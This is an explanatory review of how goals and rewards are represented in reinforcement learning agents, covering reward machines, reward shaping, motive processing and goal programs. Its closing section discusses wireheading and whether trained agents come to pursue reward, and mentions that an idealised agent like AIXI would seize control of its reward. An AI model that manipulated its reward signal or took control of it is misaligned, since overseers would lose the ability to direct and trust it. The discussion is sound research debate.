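Temporal logic is good at expressing absolute rules, such as "never hit anything". A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at every step will almost certainly hit something over an endless run, so it scores 0 under this rule, while a robot that never collides scores 1. Markov rewards and reward machines cannot give such different scores to two nearly identical policies, because a tiny change in a policy makes only a tiny change in its discounted total reward.

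A run either satisfies a temporal logic formula or does not. If neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, each policy produces a single run, so a formula cannot rank three such policies as good, better and best, as a reward easily can. Limit average reward ignores any difference that disappears after a finite time, so a robot that wrecks a hundred parcels before learning to deliver safely scores as well as one that never wrecked any.

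An outer nonlinear reward can express the task with the light. Suppose the robot gets 1 for every left press and −1 for every right press. "Left, left" is then worth 10 and "right, right" is worth −10, while the mixed policies are worth about 0.5 and −0.5. Taking the absolute value of these numbers ranks the two acceptable policies highest. The drawback is that the robot can no longer judge each press in isolation, because whether a left press helps depends on what the robot does at the other colour.

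Some of the 17 forms can express everything that the forms below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. They did not study the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation in detail, and they considered only policies that depend on the current state. They advise choosing a form to suit the task.

### Several aims, caution and keeping options open

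Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that designers might want. Like Subramani and colleagues, they require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. This standard is demanding but justified. In a complex environment a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

With several objectives, a single Markov reward works only if the designer's ranking matches a weighted sum of the separate rewards, as in "a delivery is worth three units of battery". Except in trivial cases, it cannot express "put safety first and use speed only to break ties" or "do as well as possible for whichever customer is worse off". A robot following the last rule with two customers needs to know who has received less so far, which the current state may not include.

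Markov rewards also have trouble expressing caution. Many people would prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by making each additional unit count for less. A Markov reward cannot do this in general, because making a robot's second delivery count for less than its first requires the reward to depend on how many deliveries came before. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every possible run in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a fixed amount and a change of scale. This rules out the usual formulas for risk aversion. Some environments are exceptions. If the robot gets a single reward at the end of each run, for example, the designer can reduce the larger rewards.

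The third kind, which Skalse and Abate call *modal* tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back. In any one environment some Markov reward expresses the instruction, but the designer would have to work out every state from which the agent can return to the start. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward expresses a modal task in all environments. Linear temporal logic doesn't help because it describes only what happens during a run, but branching-time logics can express many statements about what is possible.

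Such instructions could make agents safer. A simulation may underestimate how easily a robot falls down a staircase, so training the robot to avoid places where it could fall might work better than only punishing falls. A planner with an accurate model could check such an instruction directly by searching for a route back from each state it considers.

This does not rule out using reinforcement learning for the three kinds of task. Researchers have built special algorithms that use more than a single Markov reward for several of them.

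### The form of a goal and its meaning

So far, the question has been whether a given form can express a given content. Abel and Ho compare the relation between form and content to the distinction in linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, what it means. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, someone who decides to eat out less and someone who decides to cook at home more may end up doing the same things, although planning one dish is easier than planning which restaurants to avoid.

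In Abel and Ho's account of reinforcement learning, a reward is part of the form in which a goal is written, and the goal's meaning is the ranking of policies that the rewards produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Two reward functions that look quite different can therefore represent the same goal.

The distinction also matters when a designer chooses whether to combine goals or the routes to them. Abel and Ho describe a rat in two situations. In one, its goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one. In the other, its goal is to reach the same big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it first combines the goals into "reach all three" and then looks for a route, it gets all the cheese.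 Brooks's robot had a similar problem when it stopped in front of a wall, because it was adding a pull towards its goal to a push away from the wall.

This supports combining goals before choosing behaviour, but it does not favour descriptions over rewards, because a designer can also add two reward functions and train the rat on the sum. Adding stored action values is less reliable, because each set of values is correct only if the rat then follows the best route for that set's goal.

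### Adding hints without changing the goal

If different rewards can express the same goal, a designer can look for one that is easier to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds extra rewards for progress. The bonus of 0.5 for arriving in cell 4 of the corridor was meant to do this, but it led the far-sighted robot to shuttle between cells 3 and 4 forever. Abel and Ho describe the same loop in a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets a daily goal of beating the previous day's time. If only improvements count, the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. To prevent this, slower times must count against the runner.

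In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the form that the extra reward needs. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{new state}) - \Phi(\text{old state})$$

to the reward for each move. Suppose cell 4 has a potential of 0.5, the other cells have 0, and γ is 0.9. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 now earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and moving back costs 0.5. The cost comes one step later, so it counts as 0.45, and the round trip gains nothing. A direct delivery earns 0.45 for the first move and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the second, which gives a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without the hint.

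The cancellation works for any route. Each state's potential enters the total once when the agent arrives and leaves it again when the agent moves on, so only the starting state's potential remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big] = -\Phi(S_0).$$

Potential-based reward shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For this to hold, the final state of any run that ends must have a potential of 0. In Abel and Ho's terms, this kind of shaping changes the form of the goal but preserves its meaning. Other kinds of extra reward may change which behaviour is best.

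Like the original bonus, the hint helps the robot that looks only one step ahead, because going right from cell 3 now earns an immediate reward. If the designer used the cells' correct values as potentials, the shaped reward would equal the critic's prediction error, and every move away from the drop would bring an immediate penalty. But a designer who knew those values would hardly need to train the robot, so in practice the potential is usually a guess. A poor guess can slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

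### Goals that decide what counts as a state

Most of these results take a set of states as fixed and show which goals a reward can express with them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an agent's goal also determines which states it distinguishes.

Amir and colleagues give the example of walking to a park by one of six routes. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all six as the same, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to divide them into routes that pass the café and routes that don't. Amir and colleagues call such groups *telic states*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Formally, they define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, much as Bowling and colleagues do. A telic state is a set of distributions that the goal ranks as equally good.

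The task with the light fits this idea well. The colours alone were not enough, and recording the last button fixed the problem. This was the right thing to record only because the designer wanted the presses to match, not because of anything about the light or the buttons. A different task might have required a count of the presses or no memory at all.

Amir and colleagues predict that agents with telic states would learn some long tasks faster than agents that rely on reward. They imagine a rat that gets food only if it visits several places in the right order and within certain times. An ordinary state description would need to record which places the rat has visited and how long ago, and the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of places. An agent that knew its goal in enough detail could ignore everything else. However, this assumes the agent already has a detailed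 goal, which is often hard to work out from occasional food rewards alone.

A strict definition would also put nearly every policy in a telic state of its own, because two policies almost never have exactly the same chance of success. Amir and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore differences below some threshold. But suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points and three policies solve a maze 80, 84 and 88 per cent of the time. The 84 per cent policy is equivalent to each of the others, yet those two are not equivalent to each other, so the policies no longer fall into separate groups. The goal alone does not determine where to divide them, so an agent would need a further rule.

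## Designs that combine goals and signals

Many designs represent one part of motivation as a description and another as a number. A drive can determine which goal an agent pursues, or a goal can determine how good each action is. Designers can also write a reward as a small program that an agent can both read and learn from.

### From a motive to an intention

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, start from two facts about people. They have many motives that don't derive from one overall goal, and they have too little time and attention to think about them all. Beaudoin and Sloman propose a program with the same problem. A "nursemaid" looks after a nursery of robot babies by sending instructions to simple robot nannies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, fall ill or injure each other, and more problems arise than the nursemaid can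 consider. Each problem goes through several stages:

1. Something produces a goal. For example, a nanny reports that a baby's battery is low, which leads to the goal of getting the baby to the recharge point.
2. The goal receives an *insistence*, a quick and rough measure of its importance and urgency.
3. A filter compares the insistence with a threshold, which can rise while the nursemaid is busy with something important. Goals below the threshold get no attention.
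4. If the goal passes the filter, the nursemaid can assess its importance, urgency and cost more carefully, and check whether the present situation makes it unusually cheap to achieve.
5. The nursemaid adopts the goal as an intention, postpones it or rejects it. Planning and assessment can come before or after this decision.

Insistence is a control signal because it affects what the nursemaid thinks about without describing an outcome. The attached goal is a description that a planner can use. Without insistence, the planner would have to consider every problem in the nursery. The planner is still needed to work out which nanny should carry which baby where, since a signal cannot do that.

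The careful assessment need not produce a single number. At a quarter to five, someone who wants the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before the goal becomes worthless, whereas a late essay might lose five marks a day. Beaudoin and Sloman argue that people often cannot rank their goals, because goals such as health and friendship have no common scale. This conflicts with the neuroeconomists' idea of a common currency. An agent that cannot compare its goals still has to pursue one first, so it needs another rule for choosing.

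The filter is also a weak point. It has to be quick, because a careful estimate of insistence would use up the attention it is meant to protect. But a quick estimate can miss an emergency. Goals can also go out of date. If a baby dies, the nursemaid should drop the goal of saving it and every action that served only that goal, so she needs a record of which actions serve which motives. Beaudoin was still writing the program in 1991, so the proposal is an analysis of the problem rather than a tested solution.

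### A robot with a falling battery

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory is more specific about how a drive produces a goal. Each of an agent's needs has a target value, and the agent feels an urge proportional to the gap between the current value and the target. Signals of pleasure and distress teach the agent which situations satisfy which urge. A motive combines an urge with a situation that satisfies it. The agent acts on one motive at a time, which it chooses based on how strong the urge is and how likely the agent is to satisfy it. The needs include social ones, such as acceptance by others, and cognitive ones, such as reducing uncertainty.

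The corridor robot can work in a similar way. Its urge to recharge is 100 minus the battery's percentage charge. This value is the priority of the goal "robot in cell 1", while the goal "parcel in cell 5" has a fixed priority of 50. Each move uses 5 points of charge, and each step at the charger adds 10. At every step, the planner receives the goal with the higher priority.

| Position | Charge | Urge | Active goal |
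|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, at the start | 52 | 48 | Parcel in cell 5 |
| Cell 4 | 47 | 53 | Robot in cell 1 |
| Cell 1, on arrival | 32 | 68 | Robot in cell 1 |
| Cell 1, two steps later | 52 | 48 | Parcel in cell 5 |
| Cell 2 | 47 | 53 | Robot in cell 1 |

The robot turns back when it is one move from the drop. After recharging, it sets off again, but a single move makes recharging the top priority again. The robot then shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever and never delivers the parcel. Both goals are sensible and the planner works correctly, so the fault is in how the signal switches between the goals.

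Psi theory has a remedy called the selection threshold, a margin by which a rival motive must exceed the current one. With a margin of 30, the robot in cell 4 ignores an urge of 53 to recharge and finishes the delivery with 42 points of charge left. If it starts recharging, it stays until the charge passes 80, which is plenty for the trip. But with a margin of 50, the urge would have to exceed 100 to interrupt a delivery, which is impossible, so a robot with a steady supply of parcels would work until its battery died. The right margin depends on the length of the corridor and the size of the battery.

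When the margin is right, this robot does better than one that uses only goals or only signals. The drive supplies the ranking that a list of goals lacks, and the planner can still find a side passage to the charger if a crate blocks cell 2.

Psi is hard to test as a theory of people because most of its predictions are qualitative and it has many adjustable parameters. Simulations of its account of emotion can match how different people behave in experiments, but a model with that many parameters could match many patterns.

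### Choosing from a stock of goals

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) separates motivations from goals more sharply. Greed, for example, is a motivation rather than a goal because it does not specify a state of affairs, but it may give an agent a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank. In the paper's formal model, each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary, as hunger does. A motivation can take control when its strength passes a threshold or when it is the strongest.

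The agent also has a stock of known goals. One function estimates how much a set of new goals would serve the agent's motivations, given the goals it already has, and the agent adopts the set with the highest score. Another function does the same for dropping goals. Because the functions score sets of goals, the agent can avoid adopting a goal that conflicts with one it already has. Giving each goal a separate priority would not prevent such conflicts.

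Agents can also take on each other's goals. Luck and d'Inverno count even a table as an agent while it serves someone's goal of supporting a computer. They call an agent "autonomous" only if it generates goals from its own motivations. Others have to persuade such an agent to adopt their goals.

The choice of goals depends mostly on the two scoring functions, but the model specifies only that they return a number. A designer still has to decide, for example, how far robbing a bank would satisfy greed. A stock of 20 goals also has over a million possible sets, so an agent could not score them all quickly. And since every goal comes from the stock, the motivations cannot produce new ones.

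### Practising goals out of curiosity

A goal-conditioned robot can also use a signal to choose which goals to practise. One useful signal is *learning progress*, the recent change in the robot's success rate on a goal. Suppose the robot reached cell 2 in all of its last twenty attempts, reached cell 5 in three of the first ten attempts and six of the next ten, and has never opened a locked cupboard. Its learning progress is 0 for cell 2, 0.3 for cell 5 and 0 for the cupboard, so it practises reaching cell 5. If it were rewarded for success instead, it would practise reaching cell 2, and if it were rewarded for difficulty, it would practise opening the cupboard.

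Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review evidence that animals also pursue goals without outside reward, including monkeys that spent long periods solving puzzles. Molinaro and Collins suggest that researchers can study the choice of a goal like any other choice between options with different values. For people, learning progress cannot be the only source of a goal's value, because they tend to return to tasks at which they have already succeeded.

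A robot's lucky run can look like progress, especially after only ten attempts. The signal also doesn't measure whether a skill is useful. Juechems and Summerfield note in *Where does value come from?* that designers usually add curiosity signals to an outside reward instead of replacing it.

### Recovering goals from rewards

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, propose that an agent can extract goals from its rewards. For example, the corridor robot might carry parcels with red or blue labels and be able to put them down in any cell. For a red label, the rewards for cells 1 to 5 are −16, −9, −4, −1 and 0. For a blue label, they are 0, −1, −4, −9 and −16. All ten rewards fit a simple rule. The reward is minus the squared distance between the parcel and its goal, which is cell 5 for a red label and cell 1 for a blue one.

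Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, looks for a rule of this form:

$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c) - f(a)\rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

Here $h$ turns the situation $c$ (the label) into a goal, and $f$ turns the action $a$ into an outcome that the agent can compare with the goal. The last two terms cover rewards that depend only on the situation or only on the action. The agent gains a target, whereas a reward alone only measures how well it did.

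Rolf and Asada tested the method on choosing news articles for readers. The extracted goals described the data more compactly and effectively than standard methods did. In another experiment, the reward depended only on how visually striking things were, and the learner came to represent objects as goals and its own hand as the thing to bring to them.

They also prove that any reward or value function can take this form. The method is therefore general, but finding such a rule is not evidence that an agent was already pursuing a goal. If a reward depends only on the action, for example, the last term can account for all of it, and the "goal" has no effect on the reward.

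### Value as distance from a desired state

A goal can also influence a signal. Juechems and Summerfield begin by noting that an animal, unlike a program learning to play a video game, gets no score from its environment. When it eats an apple, it only tastes the apple and has to work out for itself how good that is.

Their answer is that animals keep track of their current internal state and a desired one on several dimensions, like a thermostat with many dials. Reward is then the reduction in the distance between the two. If $\theta$ is the current state and $\theta^*$ the desired one,

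$$\delta_t = \Big(\sum_i |\theta_{i,t} - \theta^*_i|^k\Big)^{1/k}, \qquad R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}.$$

Suppose the corridor robot's desired state is a full battery and no parcels waiting. Its battery is 3 bars short of full and 4 parcels are waiting. If $k$ is 2, its distance from the desired state is √(9 + 16) = 5. Delivering one parcel reduces the distance to √(9 + 9), or about 4.24, and earns a reward of 0.76.

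| Bars short | Parcels waiting | Reward for one more bar | Reward for one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

The same delivery is worth much less when the battery is the bigger problem, and nobody has to adjust the reward. When $k$ is 1, every bar and every parcel is always worth the same. As $k$ grows, the largest gap counts for more.

Juechems and Summerfield extend this to goals such as a career. A student who decides to become a lawyer can take steps that reduce the distance to that state without comparing every possible future. They also explain why experiments rarely reveal the desired state. For a thirsty monkey, each sip reduces the distance by the amount of water in it, so the experimenter can't distinguish reducing distance from gaining reward. The two would differ once the monkey had drunk enough, but the experimenter has usually ended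 the session by then.

To separate the two, Juechems and colleagues asked people to run a virtual zoo whose earnings depended on the number of lions or elephants, whichever was lower. Players gave about equal weight to how many animals an offer contained and to how unbalanced the zoo was. One area at the front of the brain tracked the imbalance, and another tracked how far each choice corrected it. This shows that people can compute such distances, but it is weaker evidence that they do so for their own goals, because the payment rule made balance the best strategy and made both animals worth money.

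Some behaviour does not fit the idea. Animals keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

Distance can also mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead. Travelling to the charger uses up charge, so the corridor robot's first moves towards it earn a negative reward. The robot needs a planner or learned values to take the later recharge into account.

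The proposal also has to explain where the desired states come from. Thirst may have an innate set point, but the wish to climb a mountain presumably does not. Juechems and Summerfield admit that the explanation is circular if people choose goals for their reward and reward is progress towards a goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest two partial answers, that some goals come from innate needs and that people copy other goals from those around them. They also think the circularity could be real and might help explain habits and addiction.

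### A goal that scores each action

The dual goal representations of Park and colleagues describe a goal by its distance from every state. They can estimate how good it is to be in cell 3 but do not directly indicate which way to move from there. Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual Advantage Fields* that the vector for the goal already contains this information.

In these representations, the value is the product of a vector $\psi(s)$ for the state and a vector $\phi(g)$ for the goal:

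$$V(s,g) = \psi(s)\cdot\phi(g)$$

For a fixed goal, the goal's encoding $\phi(g)$ is also the direction in which a change to the state's vector $\psi$ raises the value fastest. To score an action, the agent predicts how the action will change $\psi$ and takes the dot product of that change with $\phi(g)$.

If discounting is ignored, two numbers per vector are enough to show this in the corridor. Let cell $n$ have the vector ($n$, 1), the goal "cell 5" have (1, −5), and the goal "cell 1" have (−1, 1). In cell 3, the value for the goal "cell 5" is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−5) = −2, which is minus the number of steps left. Moving right changes the state's vector by (1, 0), which scores 1 for the goal "cell 5" and −1 for the goal "cell 1". Moving left reverses both scores. Goals in the middle of the corridor would need longer vectors, and Zemtsov and colleagues use 256 numbers per vector.

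In the real system, another network learns to predict the change that each action causes, with the discount included. Zemtsov and colleagues prove that if the value model is exact, this score plus the immediate reward equals the action's *advantage*, or how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The system learns from fixed recordings, and its policy imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher scores. At one setting, an action that scores 1 would count about seven times as much as one that scores −1.

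Zemtsov and colleagues tested the method on 20 OGBench tasks, training it five times on each. A separate policy set subgoals for the long tasks. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 55 |
| Without the learned prediction of each action's effect | 27 |
| Without subgoals | 26 |
| Without an extra training rule that links scores and values | 22 |
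| Same kind of goal vectors and subgoals, but the usual way of choosing actions | 10 |

The last row is the most informative because both versions use similar descriptions of the goal and differ mainly in how they turn it into a signal. In another comparison, a network that learned action values directly did worse on all nine tasks, by 7 to 41 percentage points.

The score helped in a task where a robot arm had to move a cube to a target, which required the gripper to go to the cube first. The new method's subgoals directed the gripper toward the cube, while a rival method's directed it straight toward the target.

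The gains varied by task. On a nine-button puzzle, the new method succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for an older method. With four cubes to arrange, it succeeded in only 2 or 3 per cent of attempts. The setting that controls how strongly the scores affect imitation also had to be tuned for each family of tasks.

If one vector holds both the goal and the signal, an error in the vector damages both. If the first number for "cell 5" were −1 instead of 1, every move away from the drop would look like progress. Zemtsov and colleagues warn that errors can reverse the ranking of actions in this way, and that the recordings must cover the actions the agent needs.

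Randomness in the environment is another difficulty, since the network predicts only the average effect of an action. After training on short recordings, the method's success rate in a maze with random teleporters was 89 per cent of its rate in an ordinary maze of the same size. The figures for two rival methods were 58 and 44 per cent, though both had done better than it in the ordinary maze. After training on longer recordings, all three methods succeeded about half as often in the maze with teleporters as in the ordinary one.

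### A reward with stages

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out that somebody has to write the rule behind a reward, so there is little reason to hide it from the agent. Their *reward machine* is a small diagram of stages, each with its own rewards, and events move the agent from one stage to the next.

Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 3 and has to fetch a parcel from cell 2, then deliver it. When the robot reaches cell 2, the parcel slides onto it and presses a switch.

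| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Switch pressed | Delivering | 0 |
| Delivering | Robot in cell 5 | Finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward. If the robot goes to cell 5 first, it gets no reward because it is still fetching. If it goes left to cell 2, the switch moves it to the delivering stage, and it then gets the reward of 1 after three moves to the right.

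Adding the stage to the state supplies the memory that a Markov reward needs for this task. The robot can then learn with ordinary methods, without the model of the corridor that a planner would need.

The agent can also use the diagram to learn faster. When the robot enters cell 5 without a parcel, it can work out from the diagram what the same move would have earned at the delivering stage. It also stores this imagined experience, so it learns how to deliver before it has fetched a parcel. Hindsight experience replay does something similar by changing the goal of a past run.

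Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. With the imagined experiences, it averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps. A standard algorithm that was given the stage but did not use the diagram was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

A different method learned a separate policy for each stage and managed about 6 laps. Each policy tried to finish its own stage as fast as possible, so the robot reached the end at full speed, overshot and had to turn round. This method did best on a task that required running in one direction through a series of points, because going fast at each stage was also the best strategy for the whole task.

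Reward machines have a fixed number of stages, so they cannot express rewards that require unlimited counting. They also depend on detecting events correctly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each stage as encoding the agent's progress towards the goal. If a bump accidentally presses the corridor robot's switch, the recorded progress is wrong, and the robot earns its reward by arriving in cell 5 with nothing to deliver.

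Extra rewards for progress can also seem odd because they can reward failure. Toro Icarte and colleagues automatically generated such rewards for a robot that fetches coffee without breaking any decorations. If the robot broke one after collecting the coffee, the run ended and it received a reward of 1. This did not change the best policy, because wandering forever also earned 1 and delivering the coffee earned 2, but an agent early in training still received a large reward for failing. The extra rewards helped in simple grid worlds but not in the more realistic simulations.

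### Goals written as programs

People often set themselves goals that no single target state describes. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that treating every goal as reward maximisation is also inadequate. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, propose an intermediate form, a program that describes the goal and scores whatever the agent does.

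Researchers asked people online to explore a virtual child's bedroom and invent a game for one player, with a scoring system. They collected 98 usable games, such as throwing balls into a bin, and translated each one by hand into a language based on the planning language PDDL. A typical program lists events in order (the player holds a ball, the ball moves freely, the ball is in the bin) and then specifies the points. Software inspired by reward machines runs the program on a recording of someone playing and calculates the score.

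The programs share many structures. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, though half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. A programmer or an agent can therefore build new goals largely from familiar structures, which is not possible with a reward number alone.

To check the translations, Davidson and colleagues ran each program on recordings of the person who had invented the game. In 86 of the 98 cases, the player had satisfied at least one part of the program, and in 56, all of it. The remaining cases are hard to interpret. The program may not have matched what the player meant, or the player may have failed or lost interest, since players earned nothing extra for playing their games.

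The researchers also built a system that writes new games. It learned to tell the 98 human programs from about 100,000 damaged copies, then searched for programs that scored well on this test. A hundred people rated a selection from 1 to 5 without knowing where each game came from:

| Games | Fun to play | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by people | 2.52 | 2.81 |
| Generated, with the same broad structure as a human game | 2.43 | 2.67 |
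| Generated, with a structure no human game had | 2.07 | 2.12 |

The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant. The raters did not agree much, so this is only modest evidence that the games were equally good. Most of the generated games in the first of the two groups were not copies, because different actions earned points in them. The more unusual ones often combined sensible parts that had little to do with each other, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

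These results probably make programs look more widely applicable than they are. Every player had to include a scoring system, and the researchers left out a few games that were too vague or complicated. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal like doing well in school. They suggest representing such a goal as a range of programs with different probabilities, which would leave the agent uncertain about exactly what it is trying to achieve.

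## Whether an agent trained by reward wants reward

Designers often train an agent with reward without giving it a goal that it can read, so its motives depend on how training changes it. An obvious guess is that such an agent ends up wanting reward. If so, it might *wirehead*, which means acting to raise the reward signal itself instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to indicate. The corridor robot would then deliver parcels only until it found an easier way to increase its reward.

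### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reward usually do not want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A corridor robot of this kind would rather receive its reward of 1 with the parcel still on its back than deliver the parcel and receive nothing.

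The argument starts from the claim that reward during training strengthens whatever led to it. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", but not "this will be rewarding" unless the person was already thinking it. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens steps such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" implies something every agent would want. A robot that later works out what the button does has no obvious motive for pressing it, since pressing would only make it more inclined to press again.

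Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite conclusion. One relies on proofs that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest return. The proofs assume that the agent explores very thoroughly, which real agents don't do. If people learned in this way, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw everyone to it. In the corridor, the faulty charger that gives a reward of 1 for every step would attract a robot only if the robot kept exploring. A robot that has already settled on going right never visits cell 1, so the fault doesn't affect it.

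The other argument is that training selects agents for high reward, so it must produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training equally favours robots that seek reward, the object or red things. A robot that already cares about clearing up rubbish even has a reason to avoid the reward button, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

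Turner allows that reward can become a goal, and thinks that some people do care about it. The essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world, and leaves open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. It argued partly that an agent would acquire other motives before it could think about reward, but language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped this argument and now considers reward optimisers more likely, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously.

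### A network that follows the reward

Gwern, a writer on AI, objects in *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) that the argument relies on a hasty inference from the training algorithm to the agent. An algorithm that does not plan to get reward can still produce an agent that does, just as evolution, which cannot plan, produced people who can.

Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives more reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can receive its past rewards as input. With the same training method, it learns to pull left a few times after a swap and then change to the right lever because the rewards have stopped. It does this without further training, since its weights are frozen.

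An ideal player would reason in a similar way. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the player is 99 per cent sure that the left lever is still the good one. Each failure on the left lever is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so each failure quadruples the odds of a swap. The odds start at 1:99 and reach 64:99 after three failures in a row and 256:99 after four, so the player should change levers after the fourth. Training can produce a network that behaves like this because such a network earns more reward.

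The example shows that this kind of training can produce an agent that follows reward wherever it moves. It is less clear whether the network wants reward. Gwern notes that a one-line rule could replace the network by repeating the last choice while enough rewards come in and switching otherwise. The levers also do nothing except give reward, so the agent never faces the choice in Turner's definition between reward and a finished task.

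Planning systems are a clearer exception. Another answer in the same discussion cites AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games such as Go. It chooses moves by searching for those with the best estimated chance of winning, and it is rewarded for winning. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real trained agents will resemble it.

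### Target states and success metrics

The essay that separates target states from success metrics takes a middle position. Eating an ice cream can be a target state, while the value conveyed by the resulting brain signal is a success metric. On this view, Turner is right that agents don't typically learn to pursue reward as a target state, but reward is still a success metric, so it does more than shape behaviour.

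The main argument concerns agents that keep learning while they act, because they must choose between known rewards and new options that might be better. Suppose the corridor robot gets a reward of 1 for each delivery, and an unopened door has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a drop that gives a reward of 2. Trying the door means giving up one ordinary delivery. With five deliveries left, the expected gain from trying the door is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 immediately, plus 0.1 for each of the other four. The total of 0.6 is less than the 1 the robot would give up, so it should ignore the door. With twenty left, the total is 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.1, so the robot should try it. The robot could not work out from a list of target states how many ordinary deliveries the chance of a better one is worth.

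An agent could also explore by a fixed rule, such as acting at random one time in ten, without comparing anything. It needs a quantity to compare only if it is to explore when exploring is worthwhile. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that has stopped learning. But freezing an agent's weights doesn't always stop it from learning, since Gwern's recurrent network can still learn about the levers using its memory.

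The essay's other argument is based on evidence for a common currency of value in the brain. This argument is less secure because supporters of other theories can explain much of that evidence.

### Reward as evidence

If reward is a measure of success, it must serve as both a teaching signal and something to maximise. A teaching signal should be simple enough for an animal to be born with, while something to maximise should have basic value for the agent, meaning that it is what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. These requirements are hard to combine. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this difficulty the puzzle of reward.

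One answer, nativism, identifies reward with innate signals from things like food, sex and injury. These signals suit temporal-difference learning well. De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes science and love mere means of triggering the signals, and implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. People tend to see such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can resist it when they think about it.

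The goal-based answer, which de Font-Reaulx associates with Juechems and Summerfield, is that reward is achieving goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children do well. This allows for rewards other than innate signals, but it is circular in much the same way that Juechems and Summerfield admit, because a person must already have something to maximise in order to learn a new goal. De Font-Reaulx also doubts that proving a theorem and tasting sugar play the same role in the mind.

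His own answer, evidentialism, is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this to judging distance by sight, where light on the retina changes a person's estimate, but the estimate is about the distance, not the light. Information other than reward signals can also change an estimate of value. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

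In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the same reward both teaches the agent and defines its target. In de Font-Reaulx's version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The agent never sees θ. After each step it receives an observation $o$, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief $b$ about θ:

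$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},\theta)\;b_t(\theta)$$

The agent increases its belief in the values of θ that made the observation likely. It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by its belief in each. If its model is correct and the evidence is not systematically misleading, the estimate approaches the true value.

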